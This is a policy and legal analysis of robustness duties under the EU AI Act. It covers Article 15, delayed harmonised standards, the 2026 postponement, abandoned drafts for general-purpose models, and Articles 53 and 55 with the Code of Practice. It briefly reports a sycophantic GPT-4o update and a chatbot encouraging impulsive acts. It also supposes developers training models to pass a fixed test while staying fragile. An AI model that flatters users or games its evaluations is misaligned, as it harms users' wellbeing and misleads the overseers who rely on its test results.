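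Predictability may be a better justification than control. A vendor can collect a few thousand real applications, count the common errors and estimate how often they will cause a wrong decision. It cannot estimate the risk from attackers this way, because they look for cases its tests missed. Even this argument has limits, since a sudden change in the labour market could make last year's applications a poor guide to new ones.

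The wording can also support the opposite conclusion. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which excuses a provider from doing the impossible. Paragraph 5 says only "resilient", although it limits the duty in another way by requiring only appropriate solutions. Nolte and colleagues' reading still has some support, because paragraph 4 requires organisational measures while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. The difference will matter little for many products, because a vendor that cannot tell accidents from attacks has to design for the higher standard.

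### Consistent performance over a lifecycle

The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Elsewhere it uses "lifetime", which may be a synonym or refer only to the period when a system is in use. A lifecycle could run from the first design until the provider withdraws the product. Article 2 largely exempts systems from the Act while developers are still building and testing them, unless they test under real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues therefore suggest that "lifecycle" might require providers to consider robustness during design, not just to check it before release.

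For consistency, they point to a measure that machine-learning researchers often use, the variance of a score over time:

variance = average of (score in each period − average score)²

The inconsistent hiring tool described earlier scored 92%, 85% and 93%, an average of 90%. Its scores differ from that average by 2, −5 and 3 points. The squares of these differences are 4, 25 and 9, and their average, the variance, is about 12.7. A tool that scores 90% every time has a variance of zero.

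One drawback of variance as a legal test is that it ignores the order of the scores. A tool that improves from 87% to 90% to 93% has the same variance as one that declines from 93% to 90% to 87%, but a regulator would want to treat them differently. Some variation is also unavoidable. If a tool's true accuracy is 90% and the vendor checks it each month on a fresh sample of 1,000 CVs, the measured score will usually fall between 88% and 92% even though nothing has changed. Nolte and colleagues leave the permissible amount of variation to standards and Commission guidelines, since it depends on context.

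### Testing the parts and the whole

Article 15 applies to AI systems, while most robustness research tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider must assess each component, including every model, and then combine the results to judge the system. They rely partly on paragraph 5, which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and models as possible targets of attack. This gives weak support for their reading of the robustness duty, because the list concerns cybersecurity and applies only "where appropriate".

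Component tests cannot replace a test of the whole system. Suppose text-recognition software reads 95% of photographed CVs correctly, and the model makes the right decision on 92% of those. If every misread CV leads to a wrong decision, the system is right 87.4% of the time. If the model still makes the right decision on every misread CV, the figure is 92.4%. Only a test of the whole system can show where in that range it falls.

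Component tests still help a vendor find the cause of a problem and decide what to replace. They are harder to run when the vendor uses another company's model and can study it only from outside, but Article 15 does not relax the robustness duty in that case.

### From legal wording to tests

Some researchers and authorities have tried to turn the article into practical checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists seven checks under "technical robustness and safety", a name from the 2019 guidelines. One is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In the Act's terms, it belongs under cybersecurity. The other six could apply to a hiring tool as follows (the examples are not from the paper).

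| Check | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Stress testing | Submit 10,000 CVs in an hour, including some very long ones |
| Drift detection | Compare this month's CVs with the original test data |
| Fault injection | Deliberately disable the text-recognition software |
| Fail-over | Confirm that a backup component takes over |
| Human fallback | Confirm that a recruiter receives whatever the tool cannot process |
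| Calibration | Check that decisions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time |

The list has no pass marks, so it can tell a vendor what to examine but not when the result is good enough.

AESIA gives a more detailed example of a system that identifies false reports to the police. The developer selects equal numbers of true and false reports, creates variants by randomly changing 5% of the words, and checks whether the system's classification stays the same. The worst outcome is that a small change in wording makes the system dismiss a genuine complaint.

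The procedure takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but random substitutions only crudely imitate how people write. In a 200-word report, the developer would change ten words. If one of them were "knife", the new report might describe a different event, and a different classification could be correct. A stable result would also be weak evidence of how the system handles regional expressions or an officer's typing errors. AESIA acknowledges that this kind of test provides assurance only for the samples used and recommends more extensive testing.

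### Standards for particular uses

The police example illustrates why one general test is unlikely to suit every high-risk system. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the relevant disturbances depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. Blur matters for photographs, for example, and misspellings for text. Even two systems that read CVs might need different tests if one ranks graduates and the other searches for experienced surgeons.

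The standards committees have received conflicting instructions. In a report, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, asked for a small number of general standards that were also clear enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible. In its formal request, the Commission allows sector-specific standards and expects at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from.

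The only robustness document that the European bodies had adopted by late 2025 was a technical report on neural networks, which describes three approaches. Statistical methods measure how far performance drops from a reference result. Formal methods prove mathematically that a system stays within certain limits, but they depend on restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement. The report does not specify which test a vendor should run on a hiring tool, for example, or what score to require.

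Tamponi and colleagues propose supplementing general standards, which would set out shared terms and principles, with standards for particular fields. Standards for a field such as health care would list the likely disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. The standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, to which providers could contribute new methods and lessons from experience. The repository would list which benchmarks suit which tasks and cover sandboxes, the supervised environments in which companies can test products under realistic conditions.

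A repository could be updated much faster than a standard, which matters because a benchmark can become obsolete within months. But the providers' contributions would be advisory, and following them would not create a presumption of conformity. Providers would also have an incentive to suggest tests that their own products pass, so the standards organisations would need to find enough independent experts to review the suggestions while already struggling to finish the general standards.

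### The unfinished robustness standard

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The two organisations responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

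The robustness standard is unlikely to meet that target. In its guide, revised in December 2025, AESIA still expected Part 2 of a standard called the AI trustworthiness framework to cover accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Part 2 covered transparency instead. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, listed that part and others on logging and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness.

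DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for two separate parts, Part 4, "Accuracy", and Part 5, "Robustness". The page for Part 5 showed no draft that month. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a European project that supports standards work, describes the planned accuracy standard as containing terminology, requirements and guidance and says it "is not specific to any particular sector". If the robustness part follows the same model, it will be the kind of general standard that Tamponi and colleagues consider insufficient.

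Work on related standards is further along. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard relevant to Article 9, went to national members for comment in May 2026. ISO and IEC have drafted a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. But by October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for the Act, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament briefing. Once a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity only after this citation.

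The European Commission could fill some of the gap with guidelines on applying Article 15, which Article 96 requires it to produce. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, instead address which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that these guidelines missed their February deadline and that guidance on the obligations themselves would come later.

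### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law of 8 July known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the requirements would have begun to apply to hiring tools.

The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU product safety legislation, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for the first group and 12 months for the second. The law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, found the reasons for the delay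 defensible and saw no material change to the obligations, including robustness.

The extra time may not be enough to settle what the duty requires. Work on the robustness standard began less than 16 months before the first of the new dates, and the committee must write, consult on and publish the standard before the Commission can review it. If the standard is late again, vendors will have to decide for themselves what "as resilient as possible" means and defend their interpretation to the authorities.

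As of December 2026, even the express duty of robustness in Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. A vendor does not breach it by selling an employer a tool that misses half of the suitable applicants who photograph their CVs. The employer can ask for test results and write a minimum standard into its contract with the vendor, but applicants have no contract in which to demand one.

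## The drafts of 2022 and 2023 that would have covered general-purpose models

Between May 2022 and June 2023, EU lawmakers wrote three versions of a rule that would have made model providers share responsibility for robustness with the companies that build on their models, but none became law.

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not cover general-purpose models, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). It tied its main duties to a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. The Mozilla Foundation described the result as an effective exemption from several requirements. The Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate legislation, at first made the exemption explicit. Under Article 52a of an early Council draft, selling a general-purpose system did not by itself create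 any duties. A company that put such a system to a high-risk use became its provider and took on all the duties.

Later drafts moved some of that responsibility back to the model provider, in quite different ways.

| Draft | Robustness duty for a model provider | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| French presidency, May 2022 | Article 15, applied to every possible high-risk use | Providers that exclude high-risk uses in good faith; small and medium-sized firms |
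| Council, December 2022 | All high-risk requirements, once the Commission has adapted them | Providers that exclude all high-risk uses in good faith |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Appropriate performance and predictability, among other qualities | None for open-source models |
| Working draft, 6 December 2023 | No general duty; evaluation and risk reduction for models with systemic risk | All models without systemic risk |

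### Article 15 for every possible high-risk use

On 13 May 2022, France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The stated aim was to divide responsibility more fairly along the supply chain. Article 4a made clear that the draft's term "general purpose AI system" included a pre-trained model, even one that the customer would train further, so the language model inside a hiring tool would have counted.

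Article 4b would have applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. The system's provider would have had to comply with Article 15, the rules on risk management, data governance and technical documentation, and most of the rules on instructions for use. The draft left out record-keeping and human oversight, which a model provider could hardly arrange in another company's product.

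Because general-purpose models have no specific intended purpose, references to "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules were to be read as "possible use" as a high-risk system. A model provider would therefore have had to examine how its model handles errors in CVs, loan applications, exam papers and asylum files, even if it had no customers in those fields. It would also have had to assess its own compliance, sign a declaration of conformity, monitor the model after release and keep the documentation for ten years. Vendors would have been entitled to the information they needed for their own compliance, subject to trade-secret protection.

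The invented hiring tool misses half of the suitable applicants who photograph their CVs. Its vendor would have remained responsible for the whole tool, including the text-recognition software. But if the model mishandled the few ordinary errors that this software let through, the model's provider would also have been responsible for that under Article 15.

Article 4c exempted a provider that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in the instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that customers might ignore it. A provider that discovered statistically significant trends of misuse had to act against them. A vendor that used the model for a high-risk purpose despite a valid exclusion would have carried the robustness duty alone. The provider of a model with millions of users nearly always has reason to expect that somebody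 will use it to rank job applicants, so a strict authority might never have accepted an exclusion, while a lenient one might have accepted a sentence in the terms of service. NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* reported that a group of AI researchers warned in April 2023 against letting developers avoid liability with a standard disclaimer.

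The draft also exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b. EU law defines these as enterprises with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. Because the exemption depended on the developer's size and not on how many people a fault could affect, an independent start-up with 60 employees could have supplied a model for use in thousands of products without having any obligations under the article.

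### A duty with its details postponed

The Czech presidency took over in July 2022, and ministers adopted the Council's negotiating position, called its general approach, on 6 December. That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), replaced the French presidency's selection of requirements with all the requirements for high-risk systems. But none of them would have applied to general-purpose systems until the Commission adopted an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission writes and representatives of the member states vote on. The Commission would have had 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to decide how to adapt each requirement.

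According to the Council of the EU's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the Commission would first have had to consider, among other things, a public consultation, a detailed impact assessment, technical feasibility and the nature of the supply chain. The member states would have kept the final say. The Council thus accepted that model providers should have some robustness obligations but did not specify them. The Commission might have prescribed a short list of tests with misspelt and reworded prompts, or copied Article 15 almost unchanged.

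The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the deadline for the implementing act would have been 1 February 2026. The rules on high-risk systems were delayed, and the rules for models, which were more novel, might well have been late too. Model providers would have had no obligations under Article 4b until the implementing act took effect.

The good-faith exception remained, with small changes. A provider now had to exclude all high-risk uses. It also had to respond to any misuse it learned of, in proportion to its scale and seriousness, instead of waiting for a statistical trend.

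### Parliament's list for foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a week before the ministers adopted their position, and general-purpose models became a major political issue. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, and several partners argued in a policy brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, that the Act must not exempt such models. The Mozilla Foundation, one of the partners, counted 57 other signatories. On 14 June Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

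The amendments used the term "foundation model", which roughly corresponds to today's "general-purpose AI model". Under Article 28b of the European Parliament's text, the duties applied to the model itself, whether or not anyone might use it for a high-risk purpose, and a provider could not avoid them with a disclaimer. They covered models sold as a service, built into a product or released free under an open-source licence.

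A provider would have had to design its model to achieve, throughout the model's lifecycle, appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand its outputs), corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity. It would have had to assess these qualities through documented analysis, extensive testing during development, and evaluation involving independent experts. A separate provision would have required it to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, among other things, and to document any it could not remove.

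The list in Article 28b does not include "robustness", although Parliament used the word for high-risk systems in the same set of amendments. The closest term on the list is "predictability". A model that scores an applicant differently for writing "led a team" instead of "managed a team" is unpredictable in the ordinary sense, as is a service that answers the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. Article 28b would therefore probably have covered many robustness failures. Unlike Article 15, however, it did not mention errors, faults or inconsistencies, and a provider could have argued that Parliament chose a different word because it intended to impose a different duty.

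Parliament's version was broader in that it would have covered some risks from models that behave as trained. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, would be hard to describe as an error or fault under Article 15, because the model did roughly what its training had rewarded. But a chatbot that encourages people to act on impulse poses a foreseeable risk to health, and Article 28b would have required the provider to look for it.

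For models that customers use over the internet, Parliament's Recital 60f also called for the model provider to cooperate with downstream providers for as long as it offered the service, unless it gave them enough information or control to comply alone. Had this passage been adopted, a vendor could have cited it when asking what had changed in August 2025, when server faults degraded Anthropic's Claude models. But it was only a recital, and Article 28b required only documentation and instructions.

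### How the duty disappeared

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then tried to merge the texts in negotiations known as trilogues. TIME reported, citing a parliamentary official, that the Council was concerned about how broad Parliament's rules for foundation models were. The Commission proposed two tiers of rules as a compromise.

France, Germany and Italy rejected the Spanish presidency's approach. They had already distanced themselves from it when they circulated a joint paper on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, not in the technology itself, and opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish a model card,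 a document describing what a model can do and where its limits are. There would be no sanctions at first, but the authorities might introduce some later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules.

The paper mentions neither robustness nor reliability. Under its proposal, a vendor might have learned from the model card that a model handles misspelt text badly, but the provider would not have had to improve the model. The Decoder reported that the governments also feared that binding only the largest providers, mostly American, would make customers trust smaller European competitors less.

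Ten days later the Spanish presidency sent the other governments a compromise, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency judged that Articles 4b and 28b had similar aims, though they covered different parts of the supply chain. It described its own text as containing "only very limited obligations" for models. The compromise dropped the requirements for performance, predictability, interpretability and corrigibility. The remaining obligations for all models mainly concerned evaluation, documentation, information for downstream providers and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have had to reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

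A provisional clause called Article Z could still have imposed a robustness duty on some providers of general-purpose systems, by requiring them to meet a version of the high-risk requirements adapted by the Commission. It covered systems that a deployer could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that an employer could ask to rank CVs. To address the weakness of the earlier good-faith exception, a footnote would have required providers that wanted to exclude high-risk uses to prevent them by technical means, such as making the chatbot refuse certain requests.

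The working draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, no longer included Article Z in its text on general-purpose AI. The presidency had suggested merging the article into Article 28, so the negotiators may have moved it rather than deleted it. The draft also limited the evaluation duty to models with systemic risk and exempted most open-source models from nearly all other duties. It was stricter in one respect, because it presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities, and therefore posed systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the presidency's earlier threshold.

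The words "model reliability" appear in that draft only in a recital, in a list of factors that influence systemic risk. The list also includes misuse, fairness and a model's level of autonomy. Poor reliability would thus have mattered when it contributed to a large-scale danger, such as the disruption of a critical sector. A model that misjudged one in ten photographed CVs would not by itself have posed such a danger.

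In March 2024 the European Parliament (2024) adopted a text that replaced its amendments of June 2023. The final Act does not explain why it omits a robustness duty for general-purpose models, and the joint paper and the presidency's note do not discuss the omission. Those two documents record a dispute over whether and how much to regulate foundation models. The robustness duty was probably dropped when the obligations on these models were cut back more broadly, without a separate decision that the models did not need one.

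It is also uncertain how much the joint paper contributed. The presidency's compromise relied on codes of practice, and a footnote suggested mentioning model cards. Both resemble what the three governments wanted. But the compromise kept the two tiers they opposed, and it also drew on feedback from other governments.

### Control over the cause

The legislators left no reasoning on this point, so the arguments for and against a model-level duty have to come from the wider debate. Parliament's main justification, in Recital 60g, was that a downstream provider has no control over how a foundation model is developed. The AI Now Institute and its partners agreed. Their brief, quoted in Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), called for regulation throughout the product cycle and for making developers accountable for their data and design choices.

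The incidents of 2025 support the drafts' coverage of general-purpose models, since only OpenAI and Anthropic could repair what had gone wrong. A vendor can work around a model's fault in its own product, but the fault remains for everyone else who uses the model.

Italy, France and Germany argued that a model does no harm until somebody applies it. It is also impossible to say whether a model works as intended without knowing what it is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating general-purpose models under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The problem affects even the simplest robustness test. If somebody adds a typing error to a CV, a hiring tool should produce the same ranking, but a proofreading tool that uses the same model should produce a different answer because it is meant to find the error.

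This objection defeats a general requirement that a model be robust, with one score for all purposes, but it is much less convincing against narrower duties. Whatever the customer's purpose, a reply to an English question should not contain a random Thai word, and an update should not make a model worse at tasks its provider advertises. Model providers also name uses in their marketing, publish scores for them and sell to particular industries. If a provider promotes its model for screening applicants, the model can be tested for at least that purpose.

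### Knowledge on both sides

Model providers know things that their customers cannot easily find out, such as when they changed a model, what data they trained it on and which tests it failed. Chauvin and colleagues found that asking the provider may not help. A vendor that has to meet Article 15 without this information may test for the wrong problems.

But vendors and employers know more about the setting in which a model is used. An employer would know, for instance, if half of its applicants applied by phone. Parliament acknowledged this advantage elsewhere in its amendments, where it described deployers as best placed to identify risks that developers had not foreseen.

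*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) describes a "regulatory dilemma". Rules for developers alone would burden companies that cannot foresee every use, and rules for downstream companies alone would burden firms that may lack the insight and resources to comply. The paper calls it "hardly feasible" for a developer to test robustness for all possible uses. It was criticising the Council's version, before Parliament adopted Article 28b, which was limited to reasonably foreseeable risks.

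Whether they were right depends on how thorough the tests must be. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a provider tests 25 high-risk uses in the EU's 24 official languages, with 1,000 cases for each combination:

25 uses × 24 languages × 1,000 cases = 600,000 cases

If it costs €2 for an expert to decide the right answer to each test item, the test set costs €1.2 million. Adding versions with typing errors, scanning errors or different wording multiplies the number of model responses, but these are cheap, and the right answers mostly stay the same. The provider can also reuse the set for its next model. A large developer could afford this.

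The tests would still miss a great deal. A thousand CVs cannot represent both nurses in Lisbon and welders in Gdańsk, and the vendor's instructions to the model may change how it reacts to errors. Hacker, Engel and Mauer are right that no developer could guarantee robustness in every context. That is a good argument against making the model provider responsible for the finished product, but it does not rule out requiring the provider to run a broad set of tests and give customers the results.

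Disclosure alone would not be enough, though. A vendor that learns of a weakness can choose a better model if one exists, but if every suitable model has the same weakness, only the companies that train the models can remove it.

### One fault in many products

Recital 60e of Parliament's text noted that countless other systems can reuse each foundation model. A single fault can therefore appear in all of them at once, and its effect on an individual can be worse than one would expect from the average error rate.

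Suppose a suitable applicant applies to five employers, each of which uses a different tool that misses 20% of suitable applicants. If the tools fail independently, the chance that all five miss this applicant is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. If all five tools run on the same model and miss people for the same reason, the chance could be as high as 1 in 5. Each vendor would report the same recall in both cases, so tests of individual products would not reveal the difference. Real tools would fall somewhere between the two extremes because they have different instructions and software around the model.

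This is perhaps the best argument for a duty at the level of the model, since no downstream company can see the whole pattern. It is also reflected in the draft of 6 December, which defined systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain". But the definition covers only the most capable models and serious effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. Maham and Küspert (2023), in a policy brief for a German think tank, had listed unreliability as a category of risk alongside misuse and systemic risk. The negotiators created explicit duties for systemic risk but not for unreliability as such.

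Critics could reply that nobody yet knew how to measure the reliability of such models well enough to support a legal duty. Parliament conceded in Recital 60h that expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) reported a lack of standards for dealing with uncertainty in these models. It also cited an early assessment that found low robustness in the most common ones.

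Supporters of regulation also saw a danger in premature tests. The AI Now Institute and its partners called evaluation an "active and hotly contested area of research" and warned that narrow methods could produce "a superficial checkbox exercise", in a passage reproduced in HOLO's *AI Experts Release EU Policy Brief* (2023). For example, if the law prescribed one set of misspelt questions, developers could train their models to handle those misspellings. The models would pass but remain just as sensitive to other changes in wording. Every product built on them would have the same weakness, so a bad test for models could do more damage than a bad test for one hiring tool.

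Immature measurement cannot explain why the Act treats models and high-risk systems so differently, because legislators adopted Article 15 without agreed tests and could have done the same for models. Measurement has improved since 2023, and researchers now routinely repeat tasks, reword questions and deliberately make tools fail. These methods can show that a new version of a model is less consistent than the previous one, although they do not produce an obvious pass mark.

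The critics were right about timing. Missing standards have already delayed the robustness duty for high-risk systems, and a similar duty for models that depended on similar standards would probably have been delayed too. A requirement to compare each new version with the last and disclose any decline would have needed much less preparation.

### Small firms and open models

Without a model-level duty, every downstream provider has to look for the same faults. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 vendors each spend €5,000 to retest their products after a model update. Together they spend €10 million, and a vendor with ten employees pays as much as one with a thousand. Tests by the model provider could catch common faults once for everybody, though each vendor would still have to examine its own product.

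Small vendors also have little bargaining power. Parliament mentioned this "power imbalance" as another reason for Article 28b, and it proposed a separate remedy in Article 28a. That article would have stopped suppliers of components for high-risk systems from enforcing unfair contract terms they had imposed on a small firm or start-up, such as a clause that excluded all remedies if the supplier failed to deliver what it had promised. This would have helped a vendor only if its contract promised a certain quality of service. Parliament also wanted to let component suppliers volunteer for an outside assessment, which might have given small vendors a certificate to rely on.

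A model provider would pass some of the cost of a model-level duty on to its customers through its prices. Each customer's share might be small if a large provider had thousands of them, but a university group or start-up that gives its model away has nobody to charge. Hacker, Engel and Mauer warned that the Council's rules could harm competition and open-source development, because large companies can bear the costs of compliance more easily. A €1.2 million test set would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could be prohibitive for a project with five researchers. Italy, France and Germany similarly wanted European developers to be able to compete.

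Developers of open models also cannot perform some duties. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot monitor how they use it, repair their copies or force them to install a new version. Parliament's requirement that a model achieve appropriate performance "throughout its lifecycle" would have been hard to apply to one that hundreds of other people had modified.

Yet a vendor that runs its own copy of a downloaded model avoids one of the main problems with commercial services, because the developer cannot suddenly make that copy worse. The vendor can keep the same version for years, study it directly and retrain it. A duty to announce changes and maintain quality therefore makes most sense for models offered as a service. A developer that releases a model for download could owe less, perhaps only basic tests before release and an honest account of the results. Article 28b was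 flawed because it did not make this distinction.

Exempting small developers, as the French draft did, is a cruder solution because it protects a start-up that trains a model but leaves the full burden on an equally small vendor that buys it. A threshold based on how many businesses use a model would better fit the argument about widespread faults. The Spanish presidency's compromise of November 2023 came close to this. It presumed that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had a significant impact on the market. However, the presidency used that figure to identify systemic risk, not to assign a duty of reliability, and in the draft of 6 December it was only one of several criteria for designating a model.

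## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require of model providers

The duties of model providers are mainly in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size, with an exemption for some open-source ones, and Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models. Both have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties.

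Nolte and colleagues find that the Act imposes no express duty of robustness on general-purpose models, and this applies to both articles. Neither Article 55 nor the recital that explains it mentions unintentional causes of poor performance. But several of these duties do cover accidental failures in limited circumstances, without using the word "robustness".

### Information for downstream providers

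Two of the four duties in Article 53 concern documentation. A provider must keep a technical file, which includes the model's testing process and results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires this information to give the companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act. The other two duties, to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data, have little to do with reliability.

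Unreliability is a limitation in the ordinary sense. If a provider's tests show that its model often misreads dates in scanned documents, a vendor using the model in a hiring tool needs to know, because a wrong date can turn ten years of experience into one. But the minimum list of information in Annex XII does not mention error rates, so a provider could complete it without revealing this problem. The list includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs, its licence and the origin of its training data.

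The better reading of Article 53 is that the provider must reveal it anyway. The article treats the "good understanding" and the minimum list as separate requirements, so completing the list is not enough if customers still have a misleading picture of the model. However, the provider may protect its trade secrets, does not have to fix the problem, and cannot pass on the results of tests it never ran.

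The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left Article 53 unchanged but was more explicit about a related situation, in which a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting an office chatbot to rank job applicants. Under the amended Article 25, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the chatbot's original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a change. The same wording in Article 53 would have settled the question about that article too.

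Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. A hiring tool's provider could use this requirement to ask for advance notice of model updates or the results of tests with misspelt text, although what it gets may depend on its bargaining power. Article 25 belongs to the high-risk rules, so it applies to hiring tools only from December 2027.

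A vendor that uses a free open-source model has less to rely on, because the model's developer owes neither the technical file nor the information for downstream providers unless the model poses a systemic risk. Article 25's requirement for an agreement has no such exception for general-purpose models, but it is hard to see how a developer could sign one with everyone who downloads its files.

Under the Code's Transparency Chapter, signatories document each model on a standard form before release, keep the documentation for at least ten years, and normally answer a downstream provider's request within 14 days. The form includes technical specifications, permitted uses, training data and energy consumption, but none of its main categories is about reliability.

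### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act's further duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act kept the presumption from the December 2023 draft that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, known as floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

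Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in this category.

The threshold is a rough guide to capability and does not depend on how often a model fails or how many products rely on it. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing a systemic risk. Unless it does, the provider of a model just under the threshold has only the general duties, even if thousands of products use the model.

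The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter wanted the category to stay small. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to respond, for example by updating the threshold. Recital 111, also reproduced by the Institute, likewise calls for the threshold to be adjusted as technology changes. A higher threshold would spare smaller developers a heavy set of procedures, but it would also remove their models from the part of the regime that deals with reliability.

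### What Article 55 adds

According to *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A provider may therefore have to test how its model handles typing errors or repeated requests, but only if mishandling them could contribute to such a risk.

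The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks extends to "their sources", which can include unreliability. Whether an incident must be reported depends on the harm, and the duty covers accidents as well as attacks. The cybersecurity duty is the closest in form to Article 15, but it corresponds to that article's paragraph on attacks. Recital 115 mentions one accident, "accidental model leakage", which could happen if an employee mistakenly uploaded the model's files to a public website. Such a leak would give others the model without changing its performance.

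### Whether unreliability can be a systemic risk

Recital 110 retains the passage from the December 2023 draft that named "model reliability" as an influence on systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health among the possible effects of such risks. A recital creates no duty by itself, but this one is good evidence of what Article 55 means by the sources of a risk.

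The Code is more specific in Appendix 1.3.2, which lists ten "propensities" (behavioural tendencies) that signatories must treat as potential sources of systemic risk. These include "lack of performance reliability" and a tendency to "hallucinate", or present invented information as fact. The Code does not define performance reliability, but in ordinary usage the term would cover the inconsistency between repeated runs that Rabanser and colleagues found in AI agents.

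A source of risk creates a systemic risk only if the resulting risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the supply chain. A popular model could easily meet the conditions on impact and spread. The condition on capabilities is harder to meet. Older and smaller models also make mistakes, often more of them, so a provider could argue that unreliability is not specific to the most advanced models. The drafters' statement gives this argument some support, since they asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

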